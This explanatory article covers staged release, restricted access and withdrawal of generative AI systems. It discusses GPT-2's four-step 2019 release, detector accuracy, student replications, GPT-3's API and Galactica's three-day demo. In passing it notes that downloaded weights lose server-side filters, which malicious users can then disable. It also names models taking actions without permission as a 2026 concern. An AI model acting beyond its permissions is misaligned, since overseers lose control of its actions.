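# Staged release and withdrawal of public generative AI systems: arguments and decision criteria

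## What it means to release, restrict or withdraw a text-generating system

Staged release means making a new AI system available in planned steps, with a review between steps. The developer of a text-generating system can also open it to any customer or member of the public at once (general availability), limit it to approved people or organisations (restricted access), keep it in-house, or take it back after people have begun to use it (withdrawal). Developers and their critics have argued publicly over these choices since 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its model GPT-2. The early disputes were mostly about misinformation and cheating in schools and universities. By 2026 the main worries were cyberattacks, harm to the people who use the systems, and actions that models took without permission.

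### The model and the product

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a list of numbers (about 175 billion of them in Meta's OPT-175B). To set the weights, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts them to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it and train it further.

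Most people never handle a model's weights directly but use a product that contains the model and other parts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which first used the model GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, together with a separate content filter. Such filters are one kind of safeguard, a measure that stops or detects harmful use. Other safeguards include account checks, monitoring, and misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Models are also trained to refuse some requests, and this is the only one of these safeguards stored in the weights. The others run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

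A developer can release one set of weights as two different products. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a single model under two names. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the general public got Fable 5, whose safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed. The November 2026 versions keep this arrangement. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

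Users notice the difference without always knowing its cause. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many people in July 2026 thought Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own figures, which paddo cites, the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Whether Anthropic has "released" this model therefore has no single answer, because it released one product to everybody and another to a few.

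### Six levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, sorts systems into six levels of release rather than the two categories, open and closed, that public debate tends to use. She based the levels on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
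| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected outputs | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step of a schedule | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | A page or app where they can type to the model | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection from their own software to the model | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
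| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

When a system is fully closed, the public may not know it exists. A developer can also publish a closed model's output without releasing the model. OpenAI did this in October 2026 with a large batch of mathematical results, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the batch at 722 papers and noted that the model remained unreleased.

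At both middle levels the model stays on the developer's servers, but an API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model, lets other companies build products on it and gives researchers more to work with than a chat window. People used a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective, to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project built in public, is at the open end, though its licence still forbids certain uses. Solaiman acknowledges that such licences are hard to enforce, because nobody can fully monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.

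She sees a trade-off along the whole scale between limiting risk and avoiding concentrated power. Only a few rich organisations have the data, computing hardware and commercial reach to build the strongest systems. If they keep those systems closed, they decide how the systems behave and which flaws anyone can study, and they may impose the values of a few Western companies on users everywhere. Opening a system spreads that power and lets outsiders audit the system, but it also gives malicious users access, and if the weights can be downloaded, those users can disable the content filters. Restricting access to approved users is a middle course, but the developer still chooses whom to approve, so some of the concentration remains.

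In Solaiman's survey, limits on access to language models became more common after GPT-2, and large companies had mostly moved toward closed release by the time she wrote. Models with fewer than six billion weights were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Caution could explain this pattern, since a stronger model can do more damage, but commercial self-interest could explain it about equally well. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse among the reasons for withholding components, and the survey can't separate these motives. A developer's stated reason for a restriction therefore needs checking against what the developer then did.

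The scale isn't entirely consistent. "Gradual or staged" describes how a developer releases a system, while the other five levels describe what access people have to it. GPT-2 is at the second level because OpenAI first released it in stages, although anyone can download it now. Requiring approval for users is also a separate choice, which a developer can make for either a chat page or a download.

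*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. Release determines which components are available, while access depends on whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use them. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Anyone who can type can use a closed model through a free chat page, including malicious users with little technical skill. On this account, a more closed system may well lead to more casual misuse than an open one because it reaches more people. Smaller open models are easier to run, and the smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, work on a personal computer.

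### Size, users and features

A developer can release a system in stages by varying the size of the model, who may use it, or what users can do with it.

Developers can stage a release by size because they often train several versions of one design with different numbers of weights, and the smaller versions are weaker. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between the steps. Alibaba later applied the same idea to licences. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the company put permissive terms on its smaller Qwen2 models and stricter terms on the larger ones. The method rests on the assumption that danger grows with size, and there is some evidence for that. Solaiman cites research on radicalisation in which GPT-3 had a significantly higher potential to produce extremist text than the smaller GPT-2. She takes this as a reason to begin such studies early,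 on weak systems. It also means that a reassuring result on a small model may be weak evidence that the next larger one is safe.

In staging by users, a developer first gives access to a few selected organisations and then to more. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that while the group is small and the model is on a hosted API, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption, and a flaw discovered late does less harm. The difficulty is choosing the users, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer that admits people from a few priority fields may miss contributions that nobody foresaw.

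A developer can stage a release by adding features over time, even if the users stay the same. OpenAI, for example, hosted its image generator DALL·E 2 for seven months before it offered an API. A developer can likewise hold back web browsing, long inputs, further training by customers, or the ability to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and add each after seeing how people use the last. The biggest such step is releasing the model's weights. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a version in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through an API, and the developer looks for dangerous abilities and perhaps trains the model further. It then releases the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal risk to society.

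These schedules depend on the weights staying secret until their planned release. Stability AI planned to host its image model Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A schedule also needs enough time between steps for people to learn something. Solaiman found no standard interval and estimated that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

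### What a developer can take back

While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can undo almost any step. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted the measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and permitted purposes, and shutdown. Most of these fall well short of withdrawal. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Customers build autonomous agents that the old limit had made impractical, and journalists discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit but exempts customers such as emergency services, whose work depends on the model.

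Developers cannot effectively restrict or withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines keep running and nobody can monitor them. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Gipiškis and colleagues make no distinction here between weights the developer published and weights it lost in a security breach.

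A developer that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights a year later, but it can't return to hosted-only access once the weights are public. This gives a developer in doubt a good reason to start with hosted access, but only if it expects to learn something by waiting. The reason weakens when a competitor publishes an equally capable model without restrictions, because malicious users will then use that model instead. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and disputes over open weights are largely about how to measure it.

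A company can in principle withdraw a hosted system after release, but doing so becomes harder as use grows. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline within three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been around long enough for other software to depend on it. They expect companies to hesitate much more to shut down a model built into many other products, because doing so would break customers' applications and send those customers to competitors. Cutting off access also doesn't remove the text or code that users have already generated.

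Withdrawal means ending or suspending access that people already had. It is a suspension if whoever ordered it intends to restore access, perhaps after a repair or a review. Fable 5 seems to have been suspended within weeks of its launch, since paddo mentions that it returned in July 2026 from an export ban. This also shows that the developer does not always make the decision. In a rollback, the developer replaces a released version with the earlier one, so users lose the update but keep a working system. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues advise removing several versions when this is unclear. A planned retirement is the ordinary end of a product, in which the developer announces a date and moves users to a successor. It can happen without any fault in the model, although people who relied on the old model may feel the loss just as much.

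A withdrawal can be more or less final, depending on what happens to the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between taking a model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its data, and imposing a moratorium until independent reviewers approve a return. A company that has only taken a model off the market still owns it and can keep using it internally.

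### Five questions for any decision

Decisions about a chatbot in 2022 and a hacking-capable model in 2026 have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What harm did the decision-maker fear? "Misuse" covers a student's essay and an attack on a hospital's network, and a measure that helps against one may be useless against the other.
2. On what evidence? It may come from the developer's own tests, from outside experiments or from incidents after release, and sometimes there is only a plausible argument. Tests before release have known gaps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some dangers appear only when a model meets other systems, or when users find ways to get more out of it than its makers did.
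3. What did the developer expect the delay or restriction to achieve? Time is useful if somebody spends it on research, repairs or warnings to those at risk. Otherwise the same harm arrives later.
4. Who decided? Usually the developer did, and it had money at stake on both sides of the question. Solaiman found in 2023 that no standards body existed to define a responsible release.
5. What would have changed the decision? If no test result or incident could have done so, the evidence was not doing much work. Some developers now commit themselves in advance by writing down capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must have stronger safeguards in place.

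## GPT-2, 2019: one model released in four sizes over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of mostly coherent text. Alongside *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code needed to generate text with it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

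OpenAI acknowledged that the quality of GPT-2's output varied. On subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable. On technical subjects it could perform poorly, and it occasionally described fires burning under water. These failures offer less protection against misuse than they might seem to, because a person who wants one fake article can generate ten and keep the best.

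### How the schedule came about

OpenAI feared that people could use models like GPT-2 to produce text cheaply and in bulk, including misleading news articles, online impersonations, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It cited no case of anyone doing so with a language model. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some other groups would be able to rebuild the model. It argued that withholding the model would keep the number of such groups small at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do.

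At this point OpenAI had no schedule and promised only to return to the question in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second size and presented it as one step in a series. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had revised its stance. By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", a phrase that makes the process sound more planned than it was.

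| 2019 | Weights in the largest public version | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector trained on the full model's output |

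(OpenAI's early posts label the first three sizes 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

Releasing the smaller versions first made sense if the danger lay in fluency, since they became incoherent sooner and a forger would have to discard more of their output. In May OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much safer than the full one. It added that many others could already train a comparable model, which meant that competitors were partly setting OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI also listed how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much a human had to help, signs of real-world use, demand for good uses, and the advice of experts.

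OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors or what finding would make it stop. It came closest in August, when it wrote that a partner's results, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model within a few months. It didn't specify what kind of result or how much misuse would change the plan.

From May, alongside the public releases, OpenAI privately shared the larger versions with researchers it had selected, so some outsiders examined the model before its full release. By August it had four partner institutions, all working with the full model as well as the 774-million version. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use of the model by extremists. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied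 how easily software can detect GPT-2's output after the model has been trained further.

### What OpenAI and its partners found between steps

OpenAI sorted the people who might abuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier had little skill and few resources, and acted out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for spamming websites. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments. OpenAI then monitored online forums of the sort where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk had died down by the May release. OpenAI attributed the talk to the press coverage that followed its own announcement. If so, the announcement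 attracted the interest of some of the people whom the policy was meant to keep from getting the model.

Forum monitoring can provide some evidence about the lower two tiers but almost none about governments, which have no reason to discuss their plans on public message boards. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" and added that it could not be aware of all threats.

The Cornell work was the most direct test of the worry about fake news. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 write news stories, had a person select some of them, much as someone running a disinformation campaign would, and asked readers whether they were credible. About 66% found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the larger versions the figure was about 75%, roughly the same as for real New York Times articles. Results varied between groups of readers. In one group,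 whose figures OpenAI cited in August, 72% found the GPT-2 stories credible and 83% found the Times articles credible.

Those figures describe a person and a model working together. In a follow-up study, readers scored the credibility of text that no one had selected. The average score out of ten was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to release the full model.

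This reasoning is a form of marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. Its weakness is that a developer who compares each version only with the one before can find every step small and never weigh the total. The bigger increase in credibility, 0.65 points, came between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI had already released the larger of these in August, in a post saying that results on credibility made it more cautious. Finding an article credible is also different from changing one's mind because of it, and researchers only measured the persuasive power of AI text properly on much later models.

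Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small body of writings from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this output, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

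This result was fairly bad for the case for release. Fine-tuning of this kind requires the weights, which OpenAI was about to publish, and OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings might change its plan. It published them anyway. Its November post suggests that it did so because it had seen no one outside the laboratory fine-tuning GPT-2 this way, and because a determined group could build its own model. The experiment established that extremists could use GPT-2, but not whether they would want to, given that writing propaganda by hand is not very hard.

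### Why 95% was not enough

Most of the feared misuses would matter less if software could reliably detect machine-written text, because websites could then filter it out. OpenAI trained an existing language model to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and it detected about 95% of GPT-2's texts. That rate was too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need roughly 99.9% to 99.99%.

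A made-up example shows why. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which a machine wrote 100, and that the detector errs 5% of the time in both directions. It catches 95 of the machine's comments, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so more than four in five of its accusations are false. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would catch nearly all of the machine's comments and wrongly flag about ten human ones. (Teachers met the same arithmetic a few years later, when they began to run students' essays through detectors.)

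The 95% figure was also measured under favourable conditions. Sampling methods, which determine how each next word is picked, differ in how closely they keep to the likeliest words, and each leaves statistical traces that a detector learns to recognise. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the detector had been trained on text produced by the same method. Training on a mixture of methods helped, but detection was harder when the generator was fine-tuned or larger.

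Some researchers argued that this difficulty was a reason to release models. A group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 that wrote news articles, some of which readers found more plausible than propaganda written by people. The group argued that the best defence against such a model is the model itself, because learning to produce a certain kind of text makes a model well suited to detecting it. On this view, withholding a strong generator also makes it harder for others to build a strong detector. OpenAI similarly said it was publishing the full model to make GPT-2's output easier to detect.

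The argument is partly sound. OpenAI's own tests showed that detectors trained on the largest model's output were more accurate and robust. But in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling setting, including the unreleased sizes, and anyone could train a detector on those without the weights. The samples couldn't include text from new sampling methods or fine-tuned copies, and detectors failed on such text. An attacker with the weights can also produce such text and, if the detector is public, keep adjusting it until it evades detection. It is hard to say whether releasing the weights helps attackers or defenders more. GROVER's developers seem to have had doubts too, since they initially withheld its larger versions.

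### Does awareness require access?

The decision annoyed many researchers from the start. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of The Gradient, an online AI magazine, argued against it in an open letter published there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society has to restrict access to a destructive technology such as a nuclear weapon because knowing about it doesn't protect anyone, whereas deception works much less well on people who expect it. He gave the example of photo editing, which Stalin could use to remove his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be faked. By contrast, Zhang argued, thirty years of cheap photo editing with tools like Photoshop had done society little harm because everyone knew about it. He concluded that the right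 response to GPT-2 was to make its power as widely known as possible, and that open release would do this better than a research post that only specialists read.

The letter also argued that GPT-2 was not good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals are named for their single horn but have four horns in the next sentence. Zhang argued that a malicious user could not directly deploy any of the published samples. Part of this argument needed a correction because Zhang had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the showcase. Withholding the model also raised a problem of trust, since researchers check one another's claims by running one another's code and have to take a laboratory's word when it withholds its model.

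Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the creation of fake grassroots support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, which were recognisable because nearly all of them followed the same format. Paying people to write thousands of different comments is slow and expensive, but a model like GPT-2 would write them for almost nothing. Such comments are short, so it hardly matters that the model loses track of its subject after a paragraph.

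This seems the better of the two arguments about awareness. A doctored photograph deceives only viewers who believe it, so scepticism is a defence. Astroturfing works through numbers. Readers who know that many comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may discount the real ones too. Zelikman considered several ways people might adapt. Websites could verify every user's identity, but users would lose their anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but this would produce echo chambers. Everyone could also write at greater length, but this would help only until models caught up. All of these have worse drawbacks than learning to distrust photographs.

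Zelikman conceded that a copy of GPT-2 would probably appear online within months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain from astroturfing could afford to build their own. But Zelikman argued that the delay gave lawmakers a chance to respond and provided a rehearsal on a model whose release would do limited damage, before a more dangerous one came along.

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date. Zelikman wanted some non-profit institutions to have the model under contract for specific research. OpenAI eventually did something close to both proposals, but it never committed to a date.

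Some critics made the cruder charge that the staged release was a publicity stunt. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later included "weird marketing for a trinket" in a list of hostile reactions (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). The announcement did bring OpenAI attention, but a pure stunt would not have needed four outside partners, a detector or a full release nine months later, when larger models had already made GPT-2 somewhat less impressive. The charge and OpenAI's stated reasons can both be partly true. What OpenAI did between February and November fits a sincere worry reasonably well, though it doesn't show that the worry was justified.

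### The copies

The strongest practical objection to withholding the model was that others could rebuild it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights, over five times as many as the largest GPT-2. Students also tested the objection publicly in two attempts to rebuild the model.

Connor Leahy, a student, trained a 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2 in the spring of 2019, using free computing time from a Google research programme and several hundred euros for the rest. Leahy announced that the copy would go online on 1 July, published a long defence of that choice and asked readers to find fault with it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff left the matter unsettled, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, persuaded Leahy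 not to publish. Leahy still thought GPT-2 fairly harmless, but came to believe that researchers would one day build something harmful, that by then they would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, and that publishing the copy would weaken that habit.

The copy turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released, although it had used at least as much hardware. Critics pointed out that withholding a weak model gives up little, and Leahy agreed that the gesture was mostly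 symbolic. The episode is also modest evidence against the claim that anyone could rebuild GPT-2, since small differences in the training set-up had ruined the result and OpenAI had not published its training code.

The second attempt succeeded soon after the August step, when two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-weight copy with two colleagues. They reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied it. They justified publishing the model by arguing that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed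 a language model if such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

The students adapted GROVER's code and kept most of its settings with little change. OpenAI and GROVER's builders had both tried to be careful: OpenAI kept its training code private, and GROVER's builders held back their largest model. But GROVER's published code was enough to reconstruct what OpenAI was withholding. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

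From then until November, OpenAI was withholding a model close to one that anybody could already download. Clark suspects that the policy was partly to blame for the copies because people rebuilt GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there might have been fewer if OpenAI had published the model at once. This is a guess about motives, but the subtitle of *OpenGPT-2*, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", is some evidence for it.

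Clark also argues that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024, both deliberately generous estimates. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how to train the smallest version on a single rented server. Clark's argument is decisive against withholding a model permanently, but it has less force against OpenAI's nine-month delay, because a delay has to last only as long as the preparations it is meant to allow.

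### What nine months achieved

Without the months between releases, OpenAI would have released the model with no credibility studies, no test of extremist fine-tuning and a much vaguer idea of how well detectors worked. But nearly all of this research concerned fake news and propaganda. Clark admits that OpenAI warned about impersonation without running an experiment to support the warning, and thinks the shortage of experiments is one reason outsiders found the fears hard to trust.

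The staged release also produced some restraint among other developers. Hugging Face decided against releasing the largest GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-weight version of its own text generator, citing the sizes of GPT-2 and GROVER that were already public. Several groups had full-size copies by August and had not published them. But within weeks two students published one, which ended the arrangement. A voluntary norm holds only as long as every group able to break it chooses not to, and in 2019 a group needed only around $50,000, or a successful application to Google for computing time, to be able to break this one.

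The nine months did much less to prepare for the feared harms. Detection was still unreliable in November. Lawmakers had held a hearing at which OpenAI testified, but they had not passed the laws that Zelikman hoped for. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared in February, the world would have been only slightly better prepared for it in November.

The lack of observed misuse during the nine months did little to show who was right about the full model, because hardly anyone had it for most of that time. It was informative about the smaller versions, and OpenAI reasonably took it as a reason to move up a size. A better test began in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full weights to everyone. In 2024, Clark wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with significantly better systems released much later. He also thought they had done less damage than he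 had expected.

The critics were right about GPT-2. It was a weak tool for deception, and since anyone could download it from November onward, the earlier caution doesn't explain why the harms people feared didn't follow. A defender could fairly say that nobody knew this in February, and that delaying a research model by nine months was a small sacrifice to guard against the risk. But that argument would justify delaying almost anything, and the burden fell on the researchers who had to do without the model or rebuild it.

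OpenAI predicted the dangers more accurately than their timing. Clark attributes the error to having asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, when very few organisations were like OpenAI. Large-scale abuse came only after there were simple chat pages that anyone could use. In his view, the most disruptive use so far was one that he and his colleagues had missed, the mass production of low-grade web content for money. Releasing the model by size addressed neither problem, because it controlled how well the model wrote but not who would find it easy to use or why they would use it.

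### GPT-3 and the move to an API

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release in 2020 with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It kept the weights and offered the model only through a paid API. According to the technology magazine Reboot, OpenAI cited safety as the reason for restricting access, and users could see only the few most probable next words at each step instead of the model's full set of probabilities.

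An API addresses the main weakness of the GPT-2 schedule, which was that none of the four releases in 2019 could be reversed. OpenAI could control only their dates. With GPT-3 on its own servers, it could reverse a decision to give access. A rival could still train an equivalent model, but two students with borrowed computing time could not at this scale. Outside researchers could no longer inspect the model's weights, or alter a copy on their own machines and study the result, as the Middlebury group had done with GPT-2.

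The API also made money, and Reboot calls it a lucrative business decision that helped establish OpenAI as the leading brand. This makes GPT-3 harder to interpret than GPT-2, which OpenAI eventually gave away. In an October 2022 email disclosed in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman and reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that he wanted to release a model of about GPT-3's ability that would run on consumer hardware, before the rival company Stability AI or someone else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email is about a different model, three years after GPT-2, so it can't settle what OpenAI wanted in 2019. But Altman was counting on the same effect that Clark later described with some regret, that fewer people build their own models when a laboratory publishes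 one.

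## Galactica, 2022: a science model taken offline after three days

Two years after OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API, Meta took the opposite approach with Galactica, a language model for science. On 15 November 2022, Meta published the weights and opened a website where anyone could try the model. It closed the website on 17 November, its third day, after scientists complained that Galactica wrote convincing falsehoods.

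Galactica came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers (*Galactica*, 2022). The rest included code, reference works, and databases of molecules and proteins. The team wanted to help researchers who could no longer keep up with the literature. Instead of searching for papers and reading them, a researcher would ask the model, which would answer from what it had learned in training.

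Galactica generated the titles of the papers it cited token by token, like the rest of its text, without looking them up, so nothing ensured that those papers existed. In the training text, the team had put special markers around each reference, with the cited paper's title and an author's name between them. The team had also tried identifying each paper by a code. Titles produced more correct references, but the smaller models were more prone to making up titles.

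### What Meta promised and what it had measured

The launch tweet, reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, said Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, tweeting that a user could type in some text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022).

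Taylor and colleagues had tested several of these abilities, and their paper gives the results for the largest model.

| Task | Galactica | Others in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the reference that belongs at a given point in a real paper | 37% | 8% (best search tool) |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept outside machine learning | 69% | 17% (best search tool) |
| Write out a well-known equation | 68% | 49% (GPT-3) |
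| Solve problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 20% | 9% (Google's PaLM), 34% (PaLM trained further on mathematical text) |
| Choose the true answer to questions on health, law, finance and other subjects | 26% | 21% (Meta's OPT-175B) |

These were good results for 2022, but they fall well short of what is needed to write a paper with relevant references and formulas. The comparison with search tools also makes Galactica look better than it was, because Galactica could cite a paper that didn't exist, while a failed search returns a real paper that a reader can open and see doesn't fit.

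The researchers were fairly open about this, calling the score for truthful answers low and writing that any language model needs some way of verifying its output before people use it in production. Meta's model card, the data sheet published with the weights on Hugging Face as *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", meaning that it produces fluent but false statements. But in the same paper the researchers predicted that language models would be the next interface to scientific knowledge, and the publicity gave that prediction much more prominence than the warnings.

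### Real authors, invented papers

Users got Galactica to write an encyclopedia article about bears living in space and a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Few readers would believe either, but other errors were harder to spot and more worrying. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, judged 85% of a Galactica article about him to be incorrect, though plausibly worded. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tested the model and found that it cited nonexistent papers. According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, Galactica credited some invented papers to real researchers.

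Invented references are especially damaging in science because references let readers rely on a result without repeating the work. A reader who sees a known name and a plausible title often won't check. If an author copies the reference into a new paper, others can copy it from there, and the false claim begins to seem as if it has several sources. Black predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes" in which researchers are cited for work they never did. Still, an invented paper is one of the easier errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title. Confusion between two similar methods in an explanation is harder to notice. Snoswell and Burgess, writing in The Conversation in 2022, found this kind of error when they asked Galactica about their own fields.

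Ross Taylor, who led the research, explained in a 2024 interview with Lambert (*Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*) that the team had raised the public demo's temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, which was an odd trade to make in a tool for scientists. The setting cannot explain every error, since hallucination is listed in the model card as a general weakness.

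### The critics' arguments

The critics' first argument was that Galactica made falsehoods sound scientifically authoritative. Snoswell and Burgess argued that if only experts can check an explanation, it is useless to the people who need it, though they conceded that an expert could still use the model as "fancy autocomplete". The failures above and Meta's own measurements support the critics' argument. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected more broadly that language models have no access to truth and contain information only about how words are distributed. Her objection is a weaker reason to close one particular demo, because it applies equally to every language model, including those that later became useful to scientists.

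The critics also feared that Galactica would be used to produce large numbers of plausible fake papers. Marcus called the release a possible tipping point for misinformation, and Snoswell and Burgess expected fraudsters to mass-produce papers that overworked peer reviewers would struggle to catch. The public demo was too short to show whether they were right. Closing it did little to prevent such fraud, because anyone who wanted to generate thousands of papers could download the weights.

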